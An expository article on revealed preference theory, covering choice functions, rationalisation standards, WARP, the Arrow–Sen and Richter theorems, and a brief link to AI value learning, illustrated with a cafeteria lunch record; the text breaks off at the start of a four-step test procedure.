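# When Observed Choices Fit a Preference Ordering, and What They Reveal About Values

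## Menus, choices and preference orderings

Revealed preference theory, a field of economics and decision theory, studies what an observer can learn about people's preferences from their choices. It began as a theory of shoppers facing prices, and economists later extended it to choices of any kind. Its basic question is whether a single ranking of the options could explain all of a person's choices.

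A woman eats lunch at a cafeteria where the dishes change from day to day, and a colleague records which dishes are available and what she takes.

| Day | Dishes on the counter | Dish she took |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | burrito, pasta | burrito |
| Tuesday | pasta, sushi | pasta |
| Wednesday | burrito, pasta, sushi | burrito |

Suppose she ranks the three dishes without ties and always takes the highest-ranked one on the counter. Monday's choice means that burrito ranks above pasta, and Tuesday's means that pasta ranks above sushi. Only one of the six possible orders fits both choices: burrito, pasta, sushi. Wednesday's choice also fits this order.

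On Thursday the counter has burrito and sushi, and she takes the sushi. None of the six orders fits anymore, because she took the burrito on Wednesday when sushi was also available. Her tastes may have changed overnight, she may have tossed a coin, or she may find all three dishes equally good, and the colleague cannot tell which from the record.

### Menus and choice functions

A *menu* is the set of options available to a person on one occasion, such as {burrito, pasta} on Monday. A *budget* is the menu a shopper faces, which contains every bundle of goods she can afford at given prices and income. A *choice function* C gives, for each observed menu S, the option or options the person chose from it, so C(S) is always a non-empty subset of S. The *domain* is the collection of menus from which an observer sees choices.

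A domain usually contains only a small share of the possible menus. A set of n options has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty menus. Three dishes give seven, but three of those contain a single dish and leave nothing to choose, so Monday to Thursday cover all four menus that offer a choice. Ten dishes give 1,013 menus with at least two dishes. Observing a choice from each would take about four years of working lunches, and her tastes would have to stay the same throughout. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, remarks that many results in the field assume a domain containing every finite menu, although social scientists never have such detailed observations.

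The lunch record is *single-valued* because it gives one dish for each menu. A choice function can also be *set-valued*. If the woman would have been equally happy with burrito or pasta on Monday, C({burrito, pasta}) could contain both. Such sets are hard to observe. Border suggests asking people to cross out the options they reject and treating the rest as chosen. This works in a laboratory, but shop purchases and ballots do not come in that form.

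Watching someone choose from the same menu repeatedly seems to offer a way round this, but it raises another difficulty. Border imagines going to the cafeteria on three days and taking a burrito, then pasta, then sushi. An observer could pool the days and record that he chose all three dishes from one fixed menu, or could treat the whole sequence as one choice of a plan for the week, which leaves a single observation and hardly anything to learn from it. Border leaves the question open, but an observer has to settle it before any test can start, because the answer determines what counts as an option and what counts as an occasion.

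### Preference orderings

A preference compares one thing with another. The basic relation is "at least as good as", written x ≽ y, and two other relations are defined from it. A person *strictly prefers* x to y, written x ≻ y, if x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. She is *indifferent* between them, written x ~ y, if both hold.

The relation ≽ ("at least as good as") is *complete* if, for any two options x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. It is *transitive* if x ≽ y and y ≽ z imply x ≽ z. A relation with both properties is a *preference ordering*, which ranks the options from top to bottom and allows ties.

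Completeness rules out having no view on how two options compare. Border points out that he might have no feeling that would help him choose between a holiday in Cork and one in Ayr, and that this differs from finding the two equally attractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes gaps that further reflection would close in exactly one way, gaps that could close in several ways, and gaps that nothing will close. Its example of the last is a person who cannot rank the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda. People who must choose will pick something even when they have no ranking, so an observer cannot tell from a single choice whether the person had a settled view.

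Transitivity also has well-known counterexamples. One involves 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, yet may clearly prefer the unsweetened cup to the last one. Strict preferences can also form a cycle. The encyclopedia describes an agent choosing between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, and in each comparison the other two colours seem equal to her. The cycle depends on differences that she notices in one pair of boxes and misses in the others.

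The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she regards as an improvement. She starts with A, pays to exchange it for C, pays again for B and pays once more for A. She now has her original stamp and is thirty cents poorer, and the dealer can start again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument assumes that stamps and money combine into packages she can rank, and that each swap remains worth some positive sum to her however much she has already paid. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, observe that a person escapes the pump so long as no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons contains a strict preference. Someone who cannot rank many pairs of options can still meet that condition, so the pump is an argument against such cycles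 but gives no support to completeness.

A person can have a preference ordering without being sensible. Border imagines someone with a great fear of odd numbers, who prefers $2 to $1,001 and $1,001 to $1. Offered $1 or $1,001, he takes $1,001, but if $2 is added to the menu, he takes the $2. Both choices fit his ordering. Economists call such choices "rational", a technical term that means only that the choices are consistent with one another.

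### Direct and indirect revealed preference

Border credits the economist Paul Samuelson with the principle that if someone chose x when she could have chosen y, an observer may infer that she likes x at least as much as y. Such cases make up the *direct revealed preference relation*, which holds from x to y when the domain contains some menu S with y in S and x in C(S). For example, it holds from burrito to pasta on Monday's evidence.

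The *indirect* relation extends the direct one to chains. It holds from x to y if x is directly related to some option u, u to another option v, and so on until y. The choices on Monday and Tuesday alone give a chain from burrito through pasta to sushi, although neither menu contained both burrito and sushi. An observer who infers from this chain that the woman prefers the burrito to sushi assumes that her preferences are transitive, which the colleague did not see.

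Chains matter because choices can conflict as a group even when no two of them do. If we remove Wednesday from the record, each of the three remaining menus holds a different pair of dishes, so no two choices contradict each other. The contradiction appears only when we follow the steps from burrito to pasta, from pasta to sushi, and from sushi back to burrito.

The definition of revealed preference does not require that preferences lie behind the choices, although the word "revealed" suggests it. A person who picks lunch by tossing a coin also produces a record of choices, and that record has both a direct and an indirect revealed preference relation.

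### Utility functions

Numbers can represent any preference ordering on finitely many options. A *utility function* U assigns a number to each option so that U(x) ≥ U(y) exactly when x ≽ y. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* constructs one by setting U(x) to the number of options that x is at least as good as, counting x itself. If burrito ranks above pasta and pasta above sushi, their utilities are 3, 2 and 1. If burrito and pasta tie above sushi, the utilities are 3, 3 and 1.

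The recipe works because of the two conditions on an ordering. Suppose x ≽ y. By transitivity, x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so the count for x cannot be smaller. If x is strictly better, then the count for x includes x itself and the count for y does not, so the count for x is larger. Completeness ensures that every pair of options falls under one of these cases. (With infinitely many options an ordering may have no utility function. Border's example ranks pairs of real numbers by the first number and uses the second only to break ties.)

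Only the order of the numbers carries information. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, illustrate this with five positions on a scale of preference. An economist may number them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and any observable behaviour will fit both series equally well. In the first series the top step is as large as the bottom step; in the second it is three times as large. Since both series represent the same ordering, the sizes of the steps mean nothing, and neither does a claim that the woman likes the burrito twice as much as the pasta. Economists call this kind of utility *ordinal*. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found ways to make the step sizes meaningful, but their methods require preferences over gambles as well as sure things.

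### From consumers to arbitrary menus

Nineteenth-century economists mostly thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure that was measurable in principle. Hicks and Allen credit Vilfredo Pareto with showing that observable conduct could establish at most a scale of preferences, not a particular utility function. In 1938 Samuelson proposed to go further and drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis". He considered a consumer who buys one bundle of goods at each combination of prices and income. He required that a consumer who selects one bundle over another at one combination not select the second over the first at any other.

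Samuelson soon suspected that a condition on pairs of purchases would not be enough. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to chains of purchases of any finite length, a step that Peters and Wakker (1996) also credit to Jean Ville's 1946 work. According to Bossert and Suzumura, Samuelson's theory, which was meant to replace utility, turned out with this extension to be equivalent to ordinal utility theory. Most economists never gave up the idea that preferences are mental evaluations anyway, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory* (Hands 2014) describes the field as a broad programme containing several sharply different theories.

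Later work changed which sets of options the theory covered. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1959 that the theory would be much simpler if it covered choices from every finite set of options, since the intuition behind Samuelson's condition concerns choices between two things and has nothing to do with prices. Richter's *Revealed Preference Theory* (1966) allowed arbitrary menus, so that the theory could apply to whatever choices an observer had. Afriat's *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1964, published in a journal in 1967) addressed the case closest to practice, in which the observer has a finite list of purchases and the prices the consumer faced for each.

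Richter and Afriat also make different assumptions about what the observer sees. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2014) explain in *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* that work following Richter assumes the observer sees every option the person would choose from a menu. Work following Afriat, they say, assumes the observer sees only one of these options, so an option the person didn't choose may be just as good as the one they did.

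The right domain depends on the purpose. Arrow had group decisions partly in mind, and a committee can ask whether its procedure would behave consistently on menus it will never face. Hal Varian, whom Border quotes, wanted to test whether observed behaviour is consistent with preference maximisation, recover the preferences, and forecast choices in new situations. A warning from Amartya Sen applies to the forecasts. Consumers face infinitely many possible budgets and an observer sees only a few, so a condition that holds in every observed case is still an assumption about the others.

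### The same question in value learning

Value learning, the attempt to have an AI system infer what people value from their behaviour or judgements and then act on it, involves all three of Varian's tasks. Some methods infer a numerical reward from a person's actions (inverse reinforcement learning); others adjust a language model to fit people's comparisons of its answers. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the second group to revealed preference theory and its premise that an agent's values or goals can be inferred from behaviour. *Choice via AI* (2026) applies the theory to the AI agent itself, modelling it as a choice function that recommends something from each menu, and examines when its recommendations align with the user's preferences. Suppose such an agent starts ordering the woman's lunch for her. Her choices through Wednesday give it a ranking to work from,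 but once Thursday's choice is included, no ranking without ties fits. If its designers have built it to produce one regardless, what she eats will depend on their assumption about which day was the exception. Even from the first three days, when her choices were consistent, the agent can't infer how she would rank a soup that has never been on the counter.

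## Choosing a best option versus choosing exactly the best options

Once Thursday's lunch is included, no ranking without ties fits the woman's choices, but a ranking with ties does. If she likes burrito, pasta and sushi equally, then every day she chose a dish at least as good as any other on the counter. Whether this ranking explains her choices depends on how closely an ordering has to match them, and economists use two standards.

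### Weak and strict rationalisation

For a menu A and a preference ordering ≽, let max(A) be the set of best options in A, meaning those at least as good as everything in A:

max(A) = {x in A : x ≽ y for every y in A}

An ordering *weakly rationalises* a choice function C if C(A) ⊆ max(A) for every observed menu A. Every option the person chose must be among the best in its menu, but options she didn't choose may be equally good. The ordering *strictly rationalises* C if C(A) = max(A) for every observed menu. She must have chosen all the best options, so every option she didn't choose ranks lower.

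On Monday the woman took the burrito when she could have had pasta. Under the weak standard, her colleague can infer only that she likes the burrito at least as much as the pasta, while under the strict standard he can infer that she likes it more. Any ordering that meets the strict standard also meets the weak one.

The names for these standards vary. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2016), in *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, use "rationalize" for the weak standard and "strictly rationalize" for the strict one. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2018), in *Preference Identification*, use "weakly rationalize" and "strongly rationalize". Border, however, uses "rationalize" for the strict standard. Work following Afriat uses the weak standard because it assumes the observer may see only some of the acceptable options, which Chambers and colleagues call *partial observability*.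 Work following Richter uses the strict standard because it assumes the observer sees all of them, which they call *full observability*.

### Indifference fits every record

The weak standard on its own excludes nothing. If a person is indifferent among all options, then every option in a menu is a best option, and max(A) = A. Whatever she chose came from the menu, so C(A) ⊆ max(A) holds automatically. Total indifference therefore weakly rationalises every possible record, including one produced by tossing coins. (Inverse reinforcement learning has a counterpart in the reward function that is zero everywhere, under which every action is optimal.)

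People often choose differently when they face the same options again, so psychologists and economists who ran choice experiments noticed the problem early. In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1959), Davidson and Marschak considered treating every such reversal as a sign of indifference, but wrote that in practice this "would probably make indifference all-pervasive" (quoted in Dohmen and Gerasimou, *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, 2024).

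One of Davidson and Marschak's cases was a cycle of three choices. A person takes a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}. For an ordering to rationalise these choices weakly, it must satisfy

a ≽ b, b ≽ c and c ≽ a.

By transitivity, b ≽ c and c ≽ a imply b ≽ a. Since a ≽ b also holds, a and b are tied, and the same argument ties b with c. Of the 13 ways to order three options when ties are allowed, only indifference among all three fits.

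No ordering rationalises the cycle strictly. Such an ordering would need the strict preferences a ≻ b, b ≻ c and c ≻ a, but the first two imply a ≻ c, which contradicts the third. Total indifference also fails, because it would require the person to choose both options from every pair.

An observer who wants a test that some records can fail must therefore add a requirement. The observer can ban ties, adopt the strict standard, or assume a ranking of some options in advance.

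### Forbidding ties

An ordering without ties has exactly one best option in each menu. If the record also lists one chosen option per menu, the weak and strict standards coincide, and the three-choice cycle fails both.

Bossert and Suzumura (2007), in *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity*, study a theory that requires only that a person's choice be at least as good as some reference option, such as what she already has. They forbid ties because otherwise any record of choices would fit a person who is indifferent among all options. Without ties, someone who swaps x for y when she holds x, and y for x when she holds y, does not fit the theory.

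The drawback is that people do seem to have ties. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021), 138 people could choose as many options as they liked from each of 50 menus. The options were six pairs of gift cards, each pair worth £20. An ordering, with or without ties, came close to explaining the choices of 100 people. For 83% of them, the best-fitting ordering contained at least one tie, and the average number of ties was more than three.

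Dohmen and Gerasimou looked for ties by asking 308 people to choose from the same 15 menus of money lotteries five times. About a quarter behaved as if following one ordering through all 75 decisions, and about half of that group revealed a tie between at least two lotteries. An analyst who ruled out ties would have classed these people as inconsistent, although an ordering explained all their choices.

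### Requiring an exact match

The strict standard allows options to tie for best, but the recorded choices must include all of them. It suits data that list every option the person would have accepted.

The strict standard can mislead when the data are less complete. Suppose the woman finds the burrito and the pasta equally good and tosses a coin on Monday to choose between them. If the coin picks the burrito and the colleague writes down only that, he will wrongly infer that she prefers it to the pasta. If the coin picks the pasta the next time the same two dishes appear, he will wrongly conclude that her choices contradict each other.

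Experiments can ask people to list all their best options, but Bouacida (2021), in *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, observes that most force people to choose only one. It is difficult to give people a reason to list all their best options and nothing else. At the end of Gerasimou's experiment, the computer drew one menu at random, and the participant chose from it again. If her new choice was on her earlier list, she received it and her full cash payment. If it was not, she received less cash. If she had listed the whole menu, she received a random item from it.

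These rules penalise someone for listing the whole menu when she likes some options less than others, because she may receive an inferior one. They do not penalise her for listing only one of two equally good favourites among three options. They also do not penalise her for listing a second option alongside a single favourite, because she can still pick her favourite at the end.

The results suggest that some participants did list extra options. They chose both options from 16% of the two-option menus, where listing both meant accepting a random draw, and more than one option from 54% of the three-option menus. If every participant had listed exactly her best options, she would have listed two together only if she was indifferent between them, and she would then also have chosen both when they were the only two on offer. Each three-option menu contains three pairs, so ties in 16% of pairs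 could account for multiple choices in at most 49% of these menus, which is less than the observed 54%.

Bouacida's experiment encouraged people to report ties by paying them a small fixed amount for each additional option they chose, then giving them one of their chosen options at random. Bouacida found that indifference was widespread. However, a person who slightly preferred one option might have added another for the payment, so this method may overstate ties, while other methods miss them.

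Total indifference can pass even the strict test, but only if a person chooses every option on every menu. Three of Gerasimou's original 141 participants did this, and he excluded them from the analysis because their choices were uninformative.

### Assuming a dominance order

When a record shows only the option taken, an observer can keep the weak standard and restrict which orderings are allowed instead. Before looking at the choices, the observer assumes that a ranking of some or all options, called a *dominance order*, holds for the chooser. An ordering respects the dominance order if it ranks every dominating option at least as high as the option it dominates, and higher wherever the dominance is strict. A single case of strict dominance rules out total indifference.

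Nishimura and colleagues give examples from several kinds of choice:

- For shoppers, one bundle dominates another if it has more of some good and no less of any other.
- For money lotteries, the usual choice is first-order stochastic dominance. One lottery dominates another if, for every sum of money, it gives at least as high a chance of winning that sum or more.
- For payments over time, an observer may assume impatience. Payments of 4, 3, 6 and 5 in successive periods then dominate 4, 3, 5 and 6, because the larger of the last two payments comes sooner.

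They also prove an exact test for any dominance order, using chains of options in which each step is either a direct revealed preference or a case of dominance. Some ordering respects the dominance order and weakly rationalises the record if and only if no such chain leads from an option x to an option y that strictly dominates x.

A record with such a chain must fail because each step means "at least as good as", so the whole chain implies x ≽ y, while the dominance order requires y ≻ x. The proof of the converse starts from the comparisons that the chains establish and uses a theorem Szpilrajn published in 1930 to fill in the missing ones without reversing any strict comparison. When the choices are purchases at known prices and more of every good counts as better, the test becomes GARP, which forbids cycles of revealed preferences that contain a strict step.

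The three-choice cycle fails even the weak standard if the observer knows that one option is strictly better than another. Suppose the observer knows that a strictly dominates b, for example because a is £20 and b is £10. The person took b when c was available, and c when a was available, so a chain of choices ranks b at least as high as a. This contradicts the dominance, so the record fails. The conflict comes from these two choices, since choosing a over b was sensible.

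A dominance order also helps in estimating preferences. Chambers and colleagues consider an experimenter who offers more and more pairs from a continuous range of options and after each choice picks some continuous ordering that fits the record. Even if she uses the strict standard, her estimates can approach total indifference, whatever the subject prefers, because a finite set of choices leaves gaps between the options tested, and orderings can vary widely in those gaps. If the options are bundles of goods, and both the subject's ordering and the estimates are continuous and favour more of every good, the estimates converge on the subject's ordering even under the weak standard.

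Some settings have no dominance order that everyone would accept. Nishimura and colleagues describe a policymaker who chooses among positions on several issues. She may have an ideal position in the middle of the range, so an observer cannot assume that she always wants more spending or stricter rules. Chambers and colleagues make a similar point about school choice, where a common dominance order would mean that all families rank the schools alike.

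### Matching the test to the data

The right requirement depends on what the record contains and on what else the observer knows.

| What the observer has | Suitable requirement |
|---|---|
| Every acceptable option from each menu | Strict rationalisation |
| One option taken from each menu, and a credible dominance order | Weak rationalisation by an ordering that respects the dominance order |
| One option taken from each menu, and good reason to rule out ties | Rationalisation by an ordering without ties |
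| One option taken from each menu, and nothing else | None, since every record passes |

The lunch record belongs in the last row. The colleague could move it to the first row by asking the woman each day which other dishes she would have been just as happy to eat.

A small case shows how much the requirements differ in strength. Suppose an observer sees one option chosen from each of the four menus that contain at least two of the options a, b and c. The three pairs allow two choices each and the full menu allows three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible choice functions.

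All 24 pass the weak test, because total indifference fits each of them. Only 6 fit an ordering without ties. There are six such orderings. Each determines the choice from every menu, and no two give the same choices from the pairs. Of the other 18, 6 have choices from the pairs that form a cycle. In the remaining 12, the choices from the pairs fit an ordering, but the person does not choose its top option from the full menu.

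The same 6 pass the strict standard, even though it generally allows ties. Someone indifferent between two options would have to choose both when offered that pair, but these records never show two choices.

All 24 records pass the weak standard, but only 5 still pass if the observer also assumes that a strictly dominates b. Three of these fit an ordering without ties. In the other two, the person takes a from {a, c} and c from the full menu, or the reverse, which makes sense if a and c are tied above b.

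### When some options have no ranking

So far we have assumed that the chooser can rank any two options. Sen (1997) points out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people may have to choose before they have finished forming a judgement. Their preferences may then be incomplete, in which case "best" can mean two different things.

An option is *greatest* in a menu if it is at least as good as every option there. It is *maximal* if no option in the menu is strictly better. A greatest option is always maximal. Bossert and Suzumura (2005) note in *Rational Choice on Arbitrary Domains* that the greatest and maximal options are the same when the relation is complete and every option is at least as good as itself. Under completeness, if y is not strictly better than x, then x must be at least as good as y. Without completeness, a menu may have no greatest option.

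A traveller like Border's has no view on how a holiday in Ayr compares with one in Cork. If she is also offered Cork with a free dinner, she prefers it to Cork alone but still has no view on how it compares with Ayr. None of the three options is greatest, but Ayr and Cork with the dinner are both maximal.

Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura (2002), in *Consistent Rationalizability*, use a record with this structure to separate the two ideas. Let x be Ayr, y be Cork with the dinner and z be Cork without it. The chooser's acceptable options are:

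- x and y from {x, y};
- x and z from {x, z};
- only y from {y, z}.

If a relation's only comparison between different options is y ≻ z, its maximal options in each menu are exactly the options chosen in the record. Since x is not comparable with y or z, it is maximal whenever it is available and never prevents y or z from being maximal.

Explaining the choices through greatest options requires more comparisons. Because the chooser picks both x and y, each must be at least as good as the other, so they are tied. The same is true of x and z. But y must be strictly better than z, because the chooser rejected z when y was available. Together, z ≽ x, x ≽ y and y ≻ z form a cycle with a strict step.

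*Suzumura consistency* rules out exactly such cycles, and with them the money pump. It is weaker than transitivity because it allows x and z to be left uncompared even when x ≽ y and y ≽ z. The two conditions are equivalent when every pair is compared. If x ≽ y and y ≽ z but x ≽ z fails, completeness gives z ≻ x, which creates a forbidden cycle.

Bossert and colleagues cite Suzumura's result that an observer can extend someone's preferences to a complete ordering, keeping every weak and strict comparison, if and only if those preferences are consistent. The traveller's preferences are consistent, and an ordering that extends them could place Ayr above both Cork options, below both or between them. But none of these orderings reproduces her list of acceptable options. The only ordering that rationalises the list even weakly is total indifference, which contradicts her preference for the free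 dinner.

If the observer does not require consistency, he can always turn an explanation through maximal options into one through greatest options. Bossert and colleagues do this by counting x as at least as good as y whenever y is not strictly better than x. For the traveller, this turns a missing comparison into a tie between Ayr and each version of Cork. As with the coffee drinker who cannot taste a single grain of sugar, indifference no longer carries over from one pair to the next. The observer cannot tell from the list of acceptable options whether she has no view or finds the holidays equally good but fails to notice the difference a dinner makes.

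Now suppose she must name a single destination each time. She chooses Ayr over Cork with the free dinner, Cork with the dinner over Cork without it, and Cork without the dinner over Ayr. Each choice respects her preferences, because she never turns down an option she strictly prefers to the one she takes. But together the choices form the three-choice cycle. If the observer treats the dinner as an improvement, her record fails even the weak test.

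Experiments give some support to this explanation of cycles. Dohmen and Gerasimou let participants postpone a choice at a small expected cost. Few did, mostly when the lotteries were complicated or none dominated the others. Dohmen and Gerasimou also cite three earlier studies in which people who were free not to choose made significantly more consistent choices than people who had to pick something. Some of the inconsistency in forced-choice data may therefore arise because people had to choose.

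## Testing for exact agreement with an ordering

An observer could test for strict rationalisation by trying every ordering against the record, but the number of orderings grows quickly with the number of options. Ten options have more than 102 million orderings, counting those with ties. Economists have proved that the observer can instead check the choices themselves for certain kinds of contradiction, and that if there are none, some ordering fits. The kinds to check for depend on which menus the observer has seen.

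### The weak axiom of revealed preference

The *weak axiom of revealed preference* (WARP) generalizes Samuelson's condition on pairs of purchases. It requires that if a person chooses x from a menu containing y, then whenever she chooses y from a menu containing x, she chooses x too.

Samuelson's consumer buys one bundle at a time, so his wording does not settle what to require of someone who finds several options acceptable. Border writes out four readings, two of which are equivalent. They differ on a person who chooses both a and b from {a, b}, but only a from {a, b, c}:

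- The loosest reading forbids only outright reversals, in which she rejects y for x in one menu and x for y in another. She never rejects a, so she passes.
- The strictest reading forbids choosing two options together, so she fails on the first menu alone.
- WARP accepts the tie in the first menu but rejects the record as a whole. She chose b when a was available, so she should also have chosen b when she chose a from {a, b, c}.

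WARP correctly rejects this record under the strict standard, because her choice from the first menu implies that a and b are tied, and her choice from the second implies that b is worse. The record passes the weak test, because an ordering with a and b tied above c allows her to leave out an equally good option.

### Alpha and beta

Sen divided the work of WARP between two properties, which both compare a menu A with a smaller menu B inside it.

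- *Alpha*: if x is in C(A) and also in B, then x is in C(B). An option she chooses from the larger menu stays chosen when other options disappear.
- *Beta*: if x and y are both in C(B), and y is in C(A), then x is in C(A). If she chooses two options together from the smaller menu, she cannot choose just one of them from the larger menu.

The lunch record violates alpha, because the woman took the burrito from all three dishes on Wednesday but passed it over on Thursday, when only the pasta had gone. The choices of {a, b} from {a, b} and only a from {a, b, c} violate beta but satisfy alpha, since a remains chosen in the smaller menu. (Whether a reasonable person must satisfy these properties is a separate question.)

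*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009) gives a form of WARP that combines alpha and beta. If a menu shrinks and at least one of the options a person chose from it remains, she must now choose exactly those of her original choices that remain. Alpha prevents her from dropping any of them, and beta prevents her from adding others.

Beta concerns options chosen together, so it never applies to a record that lists only one chosen option per menu. For such records, alpha alone distinguishes the 6 choice functions on three options that fit an ordering from the 18 that do not.

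Alpha and beta can miss a conflict between menus that overlap when neither contains the other. Suppose a person chooses only a from {a, b, c} and only b from {a, b, d}. This violates WARP, but alpha and beta don't detect it because they apply only when one menu contains the other. The violation becomes detectable if the observer also sees her choice from {a, b}. Alpha would require her to choose both a and b there, and beta would then require her to choose b as well as a from {a, b, c}, which she did not.

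### When the observer sees every small menu

The *Arrow–Sen theorem* applies when the observed menus include every pair and triple of options, and the person chooses at least one option from each menu. Some ordering then strictly rationalises her choices if and only if they satisfy WARP or, equivalently, both alpha and beta. Arrow proved the result in 1959 for a domain containing every finite menu. Sen pointed out in 1971 that the menus of two and three options are enough.

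One direction of the proof starts with a person who always chooses all the best options under some ordering, and only those. If she chooses x when y is available, x is at least as good as y. If she also chooses y from another menu containing x, y is at least as good as everything on that menu, and by transitivity so is x. She must therefore choose x from that menu too, as WARP requires.

For the other direction, Dean's *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization* builds the ordering from choices between pairs. Here x ≽ y means that the chooser picks x from {x, y}, either alone or together with y. This relation is complete because she chooses something from every pair.

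To show that it is transitive, suppose that x ≽ y and y ≽ z hold but x ≽ z does not. Now consider what she could choose from {x, y, z}:

1. If she chose x, alpha would require her to choose x from {x, z}, but she did not.
2. If she chose y, alpha would require her to choose y from {x, y}. She also chose x there, so beta would require x from the full menu, which step 1 has excluded.
3. If she chose z, alpha would require her to choose z from {y, z}. She also chose y there, so beta would require y from the full menu, which step 2 has excluded.

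She would have nothing left to choose, so the relation must be transitive.

The remaining step is to show that she follows this ordering on every observed menu A. If she chooses x from A, alpha implies that she chooses x from every pair {x, y} with y in A, so x is a best option. Conversely, suppose x is a best option in A and she chooses some y from A. Alpha implies that she chooses y from {x, y}, and she also chooses x from that pair because x ≽ y. Then, by beta, she also chooses x from A.

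In the proof, the choices from pairs fix the ordering, and the choices from menus of three rule out cycles. A menu of four might not expose a cycle among a, b and c, because the person could choose the fourth option. The theorem doesn't require menus larger than three, though any observed choices from them must also satisfy the conditions. For ten dishes there are 45 pairs and 120 menus of three, so the colleague would need 165 lunches instead of 1,013. However, the colleague couldn't tell from these choices whether the woman would follow the same ordering when faced with all ten dishes.

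WARP thus guarantees that choices from pairs form an ordering and that choices from larger menus follow it. A violation does not show which of these has failed. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2024) replaces WARP with two conditions that an observer can check separately.

The choices from pairs form an ordering if and only if, for all x, y and z, whenever the person chooses only x from {x, z} and chooses z from {y, z}, she chooses only x from {x, y}. The other condition is that when an option y is added to a menu containing x, she chooses x from the enlarged menu exactly when she chooses x both from the original menu and from {x, y}.

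In Schenone's example, a shopper choosing from pairs of fruits ranks apples first, bananas and kiwis equal second, and dates last. But when offered all four, the shopper chooses apples and dates. The choices from pairs form an ordering, so the inconsistency arises in the choice from the larger menu. Someone who ranks options sensibly in pairs but is swayed by what else is on offer could choose this way.

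### When menus are missing

The Arrow–Sen theorem does not apply if the observer has not seen the menus it requires. For example, suppose a person chooses a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}. No ordering strictly rationalises this cycle, yet these choices satisfy WARP because no two of the menus share more than one option. Dean (2015) points out in *Choice, Preferences and Utility* that they also satisfy alpha and beta. This is because no menu contains another and the person never chooses two options together.

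If the observer could also see her choose from {a, b, c}, any choice she made would violate WARP, because she has already rejected a for c, b for a, and c for b.

This gap matters for the data the theory first addressed, because shoppers do not choose from menus of two or three bundles. According to Bossert and Suzumura, Rose showed in 1958 that WARP excludes cycles when there are only two goods. Gale showed in 1960 that it does not exclude them when there are three or more.

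*Congruence* extends WARP to chains of revealed preferences. If a chain leads from x to y, and the person chooses y from a menu containing x, she must also choose x from that menu. When the chain has only one step, this is WARP. In the cycle, a chain leads from a through b to c, but she chose c and not a from {a, c}, so she violates congruence.

Suppose a person chose something from each menu in a domain. Richter proved that, whatever menus the domain contains, some ordering strictly rationalises the choice function if and only if the choices satisfy congruence. Economists call this result *Richter's theorem*.

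Chains that pass through ties count as well. Suppose the colleague starts asking the woman which other dishes she would have been just as happy to eat, and records the following:

| Dishes on the counter | Dishes she would accept |
|---|---|
| burrito, pasta | burrito, pasta |
| pasta, sushi | pasta, sushi |
| burrito, sushi | burrito |

No two menus share two dishes, so the record satisfies WARP. It also satisfies the *strong axiom of revealed preference*, Samuelson's version of Houthakker's condition, which considers only chains in which the person rejects the next option at every step. The only such step here is from burrito to sushi. But the record violates congruence, because ties link sushi to pasta and pasta to burrito, and she chose the burrito over the sushi. No ordering fits this record, since it would have to make all three dishes equally good and also rank the burrito above the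 sushi.

Bossert and Suzumura note that WARP, the strong axiom and Richter's congruence condition are equivalent when the domain contains every finite menu, but may not be when some menus are missing. If a record lists one chosen option per menu, the strong axiom and congruence are always equivalent.

### Why congruence is enough

Congruence is necessary. If an ordering strictly rationalises the choices, a chain from x to y means that x is at least as good as y, so x must be among the best options whenever y is. It is harder to show that an ordering exists whenever congruence holds.

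The proof begins with the indirect revealed preference relation, which is the *transitive closure* of the direct relation, the smallest transitive relation containing it. For convenience, each option also counts as at least as good as itself. The indirect relation is usually incomplete, because there may be no chain of direct preferences connecting two options that the person has never faced together.

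An *extension theorem* fills in the missing comparisons. It states that any transitive relation under which each option is at least as good as itself can be extended to an ordering that keeps all its weak and strict comparisons. Szpilrajn's original theorem covered only strict relations. According to Bossert and Suzumura, Arrow stated the version with ties in 1951 without proof, and Hansson proved it in 1968.

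With finitely many options, an observer can build the extension one unranked pair at a time. Suppose no chain connects x and y in either direction. The observer places x above y, and also places every option a that is at least as good as x above every option b that y is at least as good as. This could reverse an existing comparison only if some such b were already at least as good as some such a. But then a chain would lead from y through b and a to x, and we assumed there was none. The observer repeats the step until every pair is ranked. With infinitely many options, the proof uses Zorn's lemma, a principle of set theory equivalent to the axiom of choice.

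The resulting ordering strictly rationalises the record. If the person chose x from a menu, the revealed preference relation holds from x to everything else in the menu, so x is a best option under the ordering. If she chose y but not x from a menu containing both, the relation holds from y to x. Congruence rules out a chain from x back to y, since that chain would have required her to choose x too. The closure therefore ranks y strictly above x, and the extension keeps that ranking.

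Suzumura's version of the theorem requires only that no cycle contain a strict step, so an observer can extend the direct revealed preference relation of a congruent record without first taking its transitive closure.

### Running the test

With finitely many options, congruence becomes a question about a directed graph, which consists of points joined by arrows. Dean (2015) states the condition in a form that suits this: no cycle of revealed preferences may contain a strict step. He calls it GARP, although the strict steps here come from options that the person rejected, whereas for purchases they come from prices. The test has four steps:

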